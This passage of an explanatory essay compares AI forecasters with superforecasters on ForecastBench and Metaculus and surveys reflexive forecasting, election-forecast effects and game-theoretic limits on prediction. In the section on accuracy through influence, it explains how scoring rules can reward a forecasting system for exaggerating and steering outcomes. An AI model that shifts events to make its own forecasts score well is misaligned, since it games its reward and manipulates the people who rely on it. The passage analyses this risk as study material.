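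The prediction applies particularly to teams of people, especially those with simple automated tools. This makes it more plausible, because teams remove much of the noise that a machine could otherwise exploit. But the prediction also requires people to be near the limit of how well anyone could forecast from the evidence a machine can reach, and a machine can reach more evidence than people can. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he reported that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. A person who forecasts as well as a week's reading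 allows may therefore still be far from the limit for the evidence an AI can reach.

### The results of 2026

ForecastBench is the only continuing test that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Half its questions are about data series such as share prices, economic indicators and conflict deaths. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, gets forecasts from several language models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market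 questions.

If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one between their overall scores about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. The Institute says the results fit AI matching the superforecasters better than AI beating them.

An AI won the Metaculus Cup in September, and other AI systems came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reported. When Alexander wrote about the cup in July, users of Metaculus, the forecasting website that runs it, gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning. Jeffrey Liang built the winner alone in Texas, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

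A cup is a weak test of the best human forecasters because they may not enter. It covers only about four months, and entrants earn points for being close to the truth for as long as possible, which favors machines because they don't tire. Many people also answer few questions. In the spring 2026 cup, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd of 1,130 overall, but it also ranked 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

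Metaculus has a more careful comparison between its ten professional forecasters, or Pros, and the ten bots that do best on a separate set of questions. In the spring, described in Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, the two groups answered the same 99 questions. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus then combined each group's forecasts into one and compared them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for every season so far:

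| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The scores are logarithmic. On a yes-or-no question where the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70% probability, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 57%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 69.8%. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its Pros by mid-2027, and the results since then look, if anything, slightly ahead of that projection.

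The summer gap of 0.26 points was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). These figures imply a margin of error of about six points, so the bots could have been six points behind or six ahead. Individual bots also remained weaker than the combined score suggests. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and in the summer four of them still did.

### Objections to the comparison

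Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters had last answered ForecastBench questions in July 2024, so the Institute had to use statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI systems. They had worked largely alone and with little chance to update their forecasts, although the Good Judgment Project's experiments had shown that teams do better. This matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is specifically about teams.

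Good Judgment also argues that the questions favour machines. Even the Institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Both depend heavily on looking up statistics. Paying clients more often ask about new situations with little data. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes a similar point about AI tests in general: the easier a task is to measure, the less it tends to resemble complex professional work.

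Metaculus's comparison avoids some of these problems, because people and bots forecast the same questions at the same time. But its questions resolve within months, and there are only about a hundred each season. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but had published no results by early December. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing contest in which people could update their forecasts and decision makers chose the questions.

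Another objection is that the AI systems may be borrowing other people's knowledge. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price for each market question, and a price is itself a forecast that combines many people's views. Forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much seeing the price improved scores. On a scale where always saying 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 71 by repeating the price unchanged.

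Dominus then compared 527 entrants with the market. After correction for the number of tests, 442 did worse than the price and none clearly did better. The superforecasters and Cassi came closest to beating it. The test used the price on the day the forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as the price that entrants saw. The due-date price was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate, so the test was harder than that description suggests. About 75% of the systems on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the price that entrants saw.

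Cassi and the superforecasters each beat the market price when tested on their own. Dominus thinks it is fair to test them without the correction because other people had already picked them out. That is reasonable for the superforecasters but less so for Cassi, which the Institute had singled out for coming top of a long list, a result that is usually due partly to luck. About half the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which left little room to improve on them.

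Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently forecast US interest rates more accurately than the market. It cites September 2025, when they were certain of a cut and market prices implied a chance of a little over 90%. The cut happened, but both forecasts had made it very likely, so it would take many such cases to show an advantage.

### A shared ceiling or a crossing

AI forecasters now score about as well as trained people, but this doesn't show whether they will keep improving. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect them to stop at this level, but forecasters that were going to improve for years would have the same scores as they passed it. Two forecasters with the same evidence score equally if neither has any error left to remove, or if both have the same amount left.

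There are some signs that the machines' forecasts still contain avoidable error. De Neufville says that the machines cannot open some web pages that people can read, and that they sometimes misapply probability, are overconfident in their reasoning or miss connections that other forecasters would make. In the spring, Metaculus found that the best bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, while combinations of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots could not have helped if the best one had already made full use of the available evidence, though the difference in scores is small enough to be chance. People's forecasts also contain avoidable error if combining them with a machine's is more accurate than using either alone, which Metaculus could test with forecasts it already has.

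Agreement between forecasters is less informative because they can share a weakness, as the methods for predicting births may have done. Alexander asked two AI systems for the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One read 212 sources in five minutes and gave 7%, and the other gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave between 5% and 10%. All three may have reasoned from the same published facts in the same way. Human and AI forecasters have both underestimated the speed of AI progress, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

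Alexander expects the scores to show which view is right within a year or two. In July 2026, he put the best AI systems at about 31 points on Metaculus's scale and the Pros at 36, with AI gaining 0.9 points a month. If that rate continued, AI would reach about 42 by July 2027 and 53 by July 2028. If people are near the limit, AI scores should level off at around 36. His starting figure is a rough extrapolation, but the two predictions soon differ by more than its likely error.

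The team comparison should also become clearer, because Metaculus now runs about three seasons a year and six seasons combined would have a margin of error of roughly two points. Narayanan and Kapoor did not say how large a lead would count as meaningful. A bot lead of two or three points would be open to dispute, but one of 11 to 20 points, as large as the Pros' clear wins in 2024 and 2025, would be hard to reconcile with their prediction.

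A gap that stays near zero would be harder to interpret, because the Pros can use AI too, and both teams could improve for years without either pulling ahead. Old AI models can serve as a fixed baseline, since Metaculus can run them on new questions with the same instructions and fresh news. If the newest models keep beating the old ones by wider margins, forecasting is still improving. If the margins stop growing while the models improve at other tasks, the case for a ceiling is stronger.

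The superforecasters' published score on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024. Dominus traced the fall to the scale, which the benchmark adjusts as the pool of questions changes. The difference between the superforecasters' Brier score and the market's stayed the same, so it is a better figure to follow than the published score.

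Even a clear lead for AI on these questions would be little evidence of how well it forecasts several years ahead. A contest run by Alexander and Metaculus covers a somewhat longer period, one year. The best bot in the 2025 edition came ninth of 2,975 entrants, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*, and AI systems can enter again in 2027. Alexander also describes an experiment that researchers would like to run to test longer-range forecasts. They would remove all knowledge of recent decades from an AI, ask it to forecast those decades, and score its answers without waiting 25 years, as Tetlock had to.

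## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Unlike an AI's "forecast" of decades already past, a published forecast of next month's election can affect the outcome, because voters may read it. A forecast is called reflexive if people knowing about it or acting on it changes the probability of what it predicts. Machine learning researchers call this property performativity.

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a solvent bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because they do. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Nothing similar happens in astronomy, since predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit.

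Other forecasts are self-defeating. If a traffic app warns of a jam on the motorway, enough drivers may take another route to keep the road clear. Forecasts are often made to help prevent what they predict. Schools in Wisconsin use a system that predicts which pupils will drop out, and if it works as intended, some of those pupils will get help and stay.

Forecasting records are harder to interpret when forecasts can affect their own outcomes. Merton noted that someone whose prediction helps cause a bank's collapse can cite the collapse as proof of having been right. A good score on such a question may therefore reflect influence instead of knowledge. A useful traffic warning would get a bad score if it prevented the predicted jam by leading drivers to take other routes.

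### Whether a public forecast can be right

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that reliable economic forecasting was impossible. People change their plans when they read an authoritative forecast, so the forecast no longer fits the economy. If the forecaster publishes a correction, people will react to that too, and the process seems to have no end.

A reply came in 1954, from Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, who studied prices, and from Herbert Simon, who studied elections. They asked whether some forecast would still come true after people had reacted to it. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if the published forecast were 50%, and every extra point in the forecast wins the candidate another fifth of a point, because some voters like to back a winner. If p is the published share, then

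actual share = 0.52 + 0.2(p − 0.5)

| Published forecast | Actual share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52% |
| 52% | 52.4% |
| 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 60% | 54% |

Suppose a candidate would win 52% of the vote if the published forecast were 50%, and each point added to the forecast adds 0.2 points to the candidate's actual share. If the forecast is p, the actual share is 0.52 + 0.2(p − 0.5). The forecast is right only when this equals p, which gives 0.8p = 0.42, or p = 52.5%. If voters prefer the underdog, so that 0.2 becomes −0.2, the same method gives about 51.7%.

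The general proof assumes only that the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. A candidate's actual vote share cannot be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. So as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the actual share starts at or above the forecast and ends at or below it. If the share never jumps, it must equal the forecast at some point.

This refutes the claim that a public forecast can never be right, but it doesn't make the right one easy to find. The forecaster has to know how people would vote without a forecast and how they would respond to one. When the response is weak, misjudging it causes only a small error. A forecaster who thought the factor was 0.3 when it was actually 0.2 would publish 52.9%, and the candidate would get 52.6%.

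A statistically correct public forecast may not exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found this in a model of markets under uncertainty. The problem could arise even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast used only a very narrow class of data.

### When people respond suddenly

According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics think that the assumption of continuity misdescribes how people react, and that the 1954 result therefore rarely applies. School counsellors, for instance, often give extra attention to every pupil whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed cutoff.

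Suppose a motorway has a 90% chance of a jam, but the chance falls to 10% if a traffic app forecasts 50% or more, because every driver then avoids the road. The app cannot publish an accurate forecast, since any number below 50% is too low and any number from 50% up is too high.

If drivers have different cutoffs, the response becomes smoother. The chance of a jam might then be 0.9 − 0.8p, where p is the published probability. A definite forecast that there will be a jam, or that there won't, would be wrong nine times out of ten. A forecast of 50% would be correct, but less informative than an unpublished one. A forecaster who told nobody could be 90% sure of a jam, an entropy of 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit after publishing the 50% forecast.

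Even when everyone has the same cutoff, the app can restore a kind of calibration by randomising. It could publish 49% on a random half of days and 51% on the rest. The road would jam on 90% of days with the lower forecast and 10% of days with the higher one. Overall, it would jam half the time, matching the average forecast of 50%. These similar forecasts would therefore look well calibrated if pooled, but not if the 49% and 51% days were checked separately.

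Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can learn to do this without knowing in advance how people will respond. One suitable algorithm chooses the probability at which past errors, in similar cases with similar forecasts, cancel out. The final forecaster picks at random among the rules the algorithm used during learning. Its calibration error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observed outcomes, however abruptly people respond. The guarantee covers a chosen list of calibration checks, and for this algorithm the checks must treat nearly equal forecasts alike. The result is a much stronger answer to Morgenstern than a proof that a suitable forecast exists, but it guarantees only calibration, and a calibrated forecast can still be nearly useless.

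### Accuracy through influence

In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues brought reflexivity into the theory of machine learning, under the name performative prediction. The usual theory assumes that a model has no effect on the data it predicts. In performative prediction, the data depend on which model is in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey by two of those colleagues, write the quantity to minimise as

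PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Here θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that result from using it, and Risk for its average error on those data. A model is stable if no other model would have a smaller average error on the data it produces. It is optimal if its average error on its own data is smaller than any other model's would be on the data that model would produce.

When a forecast affects the event, the forecast with the best expected score can be far from the one that matches the event's resulting chance. Suppose an event has a 70% chance if nobody forecasts it, and publishing a forecast moves the chance halfway towards the published figure. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) uses a model of this kind for self-fulfilling forecasts, such as forecasts of inflation. A forecast of 70% leaves the chance unchanged and has an expected Brier score of 0.21. A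 forecast of 100% raises the chance to 85%, so it is 15 percentage points too high, but it has a better (lower) expected score of 0.15.

Here the Brier score no longer rewards honesty, because exaggerating makes the event easier to predict. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* similarly argues that rewarding an AI system for accurate forecasts does not ensure that it will publish a self-consistent one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as the difference between learning, which fits the forecast to the world as it is, and steering, which changes the world so that the errors are smaller.

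In an extreme case from Perdomo, the chance of an event is one percentage point above any forecast of 50% or lower, and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who randomises between 50% and slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, about the worst score possible here. A forecast of 0% is off by one point but scores 0.01.

### When retraining settles down

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models on the latest figures. In the election example, this would work if the same election could be held repeatedly. The forecaster would publish 52%, see a result of 52.4%, publish that and see 52.48%. Each round would cut the distance to 52.5% by a factor of five.

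Stronger reactions can prevent this. Suppose half of all drivers take the motorway when the app predicts half, but each extra point in the prediction lowers the actual share by 1.5 points. A prediction of 52% leads to 47%, a prediction of 47% leads to 54.5%, and a prediction of 54.5% leads to 43.25%. A forecast of 50% would be correct, but the app's predictions move further from it each time.

Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining settles on a single stable model if

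ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε measures how far the data move when the model changes. β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the direction in which training pushes the model, and γ measures how steeply the error rises as the model moves away from its best settings. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For a single forecast scored by squared error, β and γ are equal, so the distance shrinks if the outcome moves less than the forecast does. The factor is 0.2 in the election and 1.5 on the motorway.

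A forecaster who recognises the problem can often fix it. If the app published the average of its last prediction and the last result, its forecast would go from 52% to 49.5% and then to about 50.1%. But retraining leads at best to a stable forecast, which may be far from the optimal one.

### How much influence a forecaster has

Morgenstern had already noticed that a monopoly forecast affects events more than one of several competing forecasts does. In 2022, Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and a colleague proposed a measure of this influence, called performative power. It is the largest average change in users' data that a company could cause with a single action, such as changing its ranking algorithm. In their model, a company with no performative power can improve its predictions only by learning. Competition between two companies offering perfectly interchangeable services is enough to reduce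 performative power to zero.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the measure with Google, whose search engine ranks websites. In an online experiment, consistently moving the top result down cut its clicks by as much as 66%. Suppose that a shopping site gets 80% of its search traffic from Google, that 70% of this comes while the site ranks first or second, and that the average effect in those positions is four fifths of 66%. Google could then influence about 30% of the site's traffic:

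0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

The shares are illustrative, but the calculation shows why a forecaster's reach matters as well as its skill. If millions of people relied on one AI for forecasts, its errors and choices would have far more effect than those of a better forecaster whom nobody read.

### Evidence from elections

Election forecasts could affect how people vote. Some may join the side that is ahead (the bandwagon effect), while others may support the side that is behind (the underdog effect). *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* reports a survey experiment that found evidence of the bandwagon effect but no evidence of the underdog effect. A forecast could also affect whether people vote, if they think the result is already decided.

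Westwood, Messing and Lelkes tested this last possibility in *Projecting Confidence* (2020) by describing an invented Senate race to 4,151 Americans. Some people read that their preferred candidate was expected to get 55% of the vote, while others read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning, a figure calculated from the same simulated polls. The first group expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote and the second expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide.

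About 93% of participants said they would vote whichever forecast they saw, but saying so takes no effort. Westwood and colleagues therefore ran a game in which voting cost $1. In each of five rounds, 1,171 players joined one of two teams, saw a forecast, and chose whether to vote. They were told that voting would help their team, and they won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. A forecast 20 points from even odds, such as 70%, lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and one 40 points from even odds lowered it by 6.9. Changes in the expected vote share had no detectable effect on voting.

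The election forecaster Nate Silver objected that the survey had shown people to be underconfident, not overconfident. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed the dispute in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) and saw no evidence for Silver's claim, but the survey does contain some. People told that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning estimated the chance at about 70%, though they overestimated the margin of victory. People who saw only the vote share estimated the chance at about 60%. The probability forecast therefore gave people a more accurate idea of the candidate's chances but a less accurate idea of the margin.

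It is less clear whether this keeps real voters at home. Players in the game had no party loyalty or sense of civic duty to motivate them, and only a few dollars at stake. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen also found that people read too much into win probabilities, but four of their studies, with a total of 854 people, found no significant effect on whether people intended to vote. Westwood and colleagues reply that asking people whether they intend to vote cannot reveal an effect when nearly everyone says yes.

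Field experiments have also produced conflicting results. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, showed voters polls that suggested either a close race or a lopsided one. The polls changed what people believed about the race but not whether they voted, and a much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect. Vote shares made no detectable difference in the game either, so these results do not directly contradict it. But Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, did find an increase in turnout.

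In *Swaying the Public*, Yang, Cai and colleagues showed real forecasts to 1,327 people during the 2022 US midterm elections. The forecasts slightly increased participants' intention to take part in the election. One of the largest estimates in the other direction comes from French overseas territories, where voting after exit polls were released lowered turnout by 12 points. But exit polls nearly reveal the result, so this estimate is a poor guide to the effect of an uncertain forecast weeks earlier.

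Together these studies suggest that forecasts affect people's beliefs about a race more reliably than their behavior. If a forecast kept 1% of the leading side's supporters at home, a 52% share would become about 51.7%. That shift of about 0.3 points is much smaller than the usual polling error, so it would hardly matter to a forecaster except in a very close race, such as Michigan in 2016, which Hillary Clinton lost by 0.2 points.

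Forecasts can also influence other forecasts. On election night in 2018, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. The Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose by a few hundredths of a percentage point. Little else was happening at the time, so the forecast probably caused both changes, though one episode isn't proof. When several forecasters agree, they may therefore be reacting to one another's mistakes.

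Prediction markets have raised the same concern more recently. *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers* (Levy, 2026) reports that before the November 2026 midterms, officials worried that large bets could affect fundraising or that long odds could discourage people from voting. *When Predictions Become News* points out that a gambler who wanted to influence an election this way would have to change the price, and the price would then have to influence voters. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* says it is too soon to know how much influence the markets have.

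### What a more intelligent forecaster could do

Joel Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026) that reflexivity puts a lasting limit on AI's ability to predict. Governments react to each other's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain, so he expects social and political prediction to remain less accurate than weather forecasting. Feedback can make an event less predictable, as when drivers respond to a forecast of a traffic jam, but a self-fulfilling forecast can make an outcome nearly certain. Brenner's argument is stronger where people deliberately try to make predictions about them fail, as governments often do.

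Greater intelligence helps most with the problem that Morgenstern raised. A forecaster who understands how people will respond can calculate the self-consistent forecast without publishing a series of wrong ones. Learning how they will respond is harder, because past data don't show how people would have reacted to forecasts very different from the ones they saw. No one can be certain what depositors would do after a forecast that their bank will fail until someone publishes it.

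Even a forecaster who knew the response perfectly might find several forecasts that would come true. Suppose that when a trusted forecaster predicts that a share p of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money, the share who do so is

3p² − 2p³

If the forecast is that 10% of depositors will withdraw, about 3% do, and if it is 60%, about 65% do. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% are all exactly right. The 50% forecast is unstable, because a forecaster who started slightly above or below it and kept updating would move away from it. The forecasts of 0% and 100% are stable, and both leave no uncertainty about the outcome. The bank survives at 0% and fails at 100%.

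The forecasts that every depositor will withdraw and that none will would each come true if published, so accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one over the other. More data about the depositors wouldn't help, because the forecaster already knows exactly how they will respond to each forecast. Choosing which forecast to publish therefore decides what the depositors do, even if the forecaster cares only about being right. If an automatic system first predicted that 60% would withdraw, then published the share who actually did as its next forecast, and kept repeating this, it would soon predict, correctly, that everyone would withdraw, whereas starting at 40% would lead it to predict, just as accurately, that nobody would.

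## Predicting opponents who predict back

The depositors in that example react to a forecast but don't care whether it comes true, whereas opponents usually do. A general, a poker player or a fugitive is worse off if the other side foresees their next move, so they try to work out what the other side expects and do something different.

### Holmes, Moriarty and the coin

Morgenstern took his example from a detective story, which Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) describes. Sherlock Holmes flees London on a train to Dover, where he hopes to escape to the Continent. Professor Moriarty is pursuing him and will kill him if they meet. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work that out and get off there too, in which case Holmes should stay on the train. Moriarty can work that out as well. Each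 step of reasoning reverses the conclusion of the one before, and if both men were more intelligent, they would only take more steps.

Morgenstern used the story in 1928 and again in 1935. According to the economist Yasuhiro Sakai, he saw in it a puzzle that nobody had solved. But the mathematician John von Neumann had published a solution in 1928. The simplest illustration is matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins a point from the second if the sides match and loses a point if they don't.

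Suppose the second player shows heads 60% of the time. A first player who has noticed this will show heads every time, winning six rounds in ten and losing four, for an average gain of 0.2 points a round. If the second player tosses the coin instead, the first player wins half the rounds whatever they do. For a first player who knows exactly how the opponent chooses, the results are these:

| How the opponent chooses | Entropy of the next move | Rounds won | Average gain per round |
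|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates heads and tails | 0 bits | 100% | 1 |
| Shows heads at random 60% of the time | 0.97 bits | 60% | 0.2 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 1 bit | 50% | 0 |

The opponent who alternates shows heads exactly half the time and still loses every round, so an even split is not enough. Each move must also be independent of the ones before it. The 60% opponent is almost as hard to predict as a fair coin, but the small difference loses them an average of a fifth of a point per round. No amount of data or intelligence helps against an opponent who plays like a fair coin, because that opponent has deliberately created aleatory uncertainty.

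A player who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin wins only half the rounds, even against a poor player. To exploit an opponent who favours heads, the player has to favour heads too, which a better predictor could then exploit. Randomizing also works only if there are several acceptable options. An army with one usable road can't make itself unpredictable by tossing a coin without sometimes choosing a route it can't use.

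In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern applied the method to the train. They valued Holmes's death at 100 for Moriarty and his escape through Dover at −50. If Holmes got off at Canterbury while Moriarty went on to Dover, they counted it as a draw, worth 0. Moriarty should then go to Dover with a probability of 60%, and Holmes should get off at Canterbury with a probability of 60%. The chance that they meet is

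0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

If Holmes randomizes in this way, Canterbury and Dover are each worth 40 to Moriarty on average, so it makes no difference how clever Moriarty is. The regress stops because neither man needs to guess where the other will be. Holmes still has a 48% chance of dying, but he has limited what Moriarty can gain by outthinking him. In the story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and Moriarty goes on to Dover, which is the most likely of the four combinations of stops under the solution, at 36%. The two characters appealed so much to von Neumann and Morgenstern that they played a part in the creation of game theory, according to Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*.

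### A person determined to be unpredictable

The philosopher Michael Scriven thought that a person could do even better than tossing a coin. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, describes someone who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option they end up with. He says this is common in cards, business, love and war. His argument that nobody can predict such a person goes as follows:

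1. Suppose the predictor's information about the person implies that they will choose option A.
2. The person knows what information the predictor has, and has time to draw the same conclusion from it before choosing.
3. The person therefore works out that the prediction is A, and chooses something else.
4. So the information implies either a false prediction or none at all.

A traffic app could make an accurate forecast by keeping it secret from drivers, but secrecy doesn't help here because the person can work out the forecast without hearing it. Reversing the forecast doesn't help either, because the person would work out the reversal too. If the person chose between two options by tossing a coin, the predictor would be right half the time, but with Scriven's method it would never be right. Scriven's method resembles Legg's recipe for a sequence that defeats a given predictor.

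In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson point out that the argument tacitly assumes the person and the predictor can both finish their calculations, each of which includes the other. Say the person can carry out a million steps of reasoning before choosing. A predictor who follows all of them needs more than a million steps. The person can't copy the predictor's work in only a million, so the prediction succeeds. A person with two million steps might escape this predictor, but not a predictor with three million.

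For any given person there could be a predictor able to do enough calculation, and for any given predictor there could be a person able to escape, but Scriven needs a person who could escape every possible predictor. Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think that the person and the predictor could both finish their calculations when facing each other, and they treat Scriven's proof as a demonstration that they can't. They also consider a person who may put off choosing for as long as the copying takes. If the predictor has unlimited time too, neither ever stops, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

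Their reply seems right, and it makes unpredictability depend on who can calculate more before the deadline. A person who tries to outwit a far more intelligent predictor by reasoning will probably fail. Choosing by coin toss, or better, by a device driven by radioactive decay, protects the person regardless of who thinks faster. Scriven recommends such a device to anyone who can't reconstruct the prediction. Lewis and Richardson accept that it would make a person as unpredictable as anything else in physics, but no more so.

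Scriven also admits that the predictor can succeed by using facts the person doesn't know it has, or a pattern in their behaviour that they have never noticed. This exception matters in practice because most people have little idea what a company or a government has recorded about them, so they could not reconstruct its forecasts even with unlimited time.

### Whether rational players can learn to predict each other

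Opponents who meet many times can learn from each other's past moves. If they randomize, each can learn at most the probability of the other's moves. Game theorists expect such learning to end in a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the other's. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that two players who update their beliefs about each other's strategies correctly will learn to predict each other, provided their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. This condition has become known as a grain of truth. When it holds, their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium.

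*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that it is harder than it looks for players to allow for the strategies their opponents actually use. No method of prediction works against every opponent. If each player shows one side of a coin, an opponent who always shows the side the method considers less likely makes every forecast wrong by at least 50 percentage points. Players therefore have to assume that their opponent's strategy belongs to some limited set, but the best reply to a strategy in that set is often outside it.

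Suppose each player assumes that the other is tossing a bent coin with a fixed but unknown chance of heads. After 100 rounds, the player who wants to match has seen 53 heads, puts the chance of heads at about 53%, and so shows heads for certain. When the count later favours tails, the player shows tails for certain. The count determines each choice, yet the opponent keeps forecasting near-even odds. More rounds won't correct the mistake, because the opponent never considered that the player might be choosing this way.

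Nachbar proves that the problem is general. His theorem covers any set of strategies that meets a few conditions. The set must be chosen without regard to what the players stand to win, and by the same criteria for both players. If it contains a strategy, it must also contain trivial variations of that strategy, such as one that swaps heads and tails. For every strategy that uses randomness, it must contain a similar one that doesn't. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, no beliefs let both players learn to predict every strategy in the set and also find a best reply within it. The same holds in most other games if the players care little enough about future rounds, except games in which some player has an action that is never worse than the alternatives.

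The set might contain, for example, every strategy up to some level of complexity. A player who could predict all of them would need a more complex strategy to exploit those predictions, and an opponent with the same beliefs would not expect that strategy. Nachbar concludes that being open-minded and choosing well are not enough to ensure that players learn to predict each other. Their beliefs must also be somewhat compatible before they start. He does not claim that learning is bound to fail, or even that failure is likely.

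### When each player's tastes are private

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) shows that in some games, no better way of learning would avoid the problem if neither player knows exactly what the other wants. In the paper's example, A and B play matching pennies every day for snacks. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a Coke, and if A shows tails and B shows heads, A buys B a bag of crisps.

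A rational player tosses a coin only if both sides are exactly equally good. Say B's experience so far leads her to put the chance that A will show heads at 12.7%. She is indifferent between heads and tails only if

0.127 × u(buy an ice cream) + 0.873 × u(eat crisps) = 0.127 × u(drink a Coke) + 0.873 × u(buy a shake)

where u is how much she likes each outcome. Her tastes were fixed before the game and could have taken any value within a range, so the chance that the two sides balance exactly is zero. She therefore picks one side for certain, and for the same reason so does A. If both predicted well, A would know B's choice and match it, while B would know A's choice and avoid matching it. They can't both succeed, so at least one of them is predicting badly.

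This simple version, which goes back to James Jordan's 1993 work, applies to players who think only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead. They assume that the players are perfectly rational, that they learn only from each other's moves, and that small random differences in their payoffs are private. In the underlying game, one player's gain must be the other's loss, and every equilibrium must give every move some probability. Under these conditions, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning rules they use. According to Foster and Young's published abstract, the forecasts are badly wrong in "a positive fraction" of rounds, though not necessarily all.

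The proof depends heavily on the assumption of perfect rationality. Real players might toss a coin whenever two options were worth nearly the same to them, and then the proof would not apply. But imperfectly rational players face difficulties too. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) describes a result by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that if players gradually adjust their behaviour to improve their own payoffs, without knowing one another's, no stable method of doing so can lead them to every Nash equilibrium.

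An outsider may find the game easier to predict than the players do. Foster and Young note that the long-run frequencies of the players' moves can approach the equilibrium even when neither player can forecast the next move. Someone watching the daily game could then predict roughly how many ice creams B will buy in a year, even though A still can't predict whether B will buy one tomorrow.

### Replies to the impossibility results

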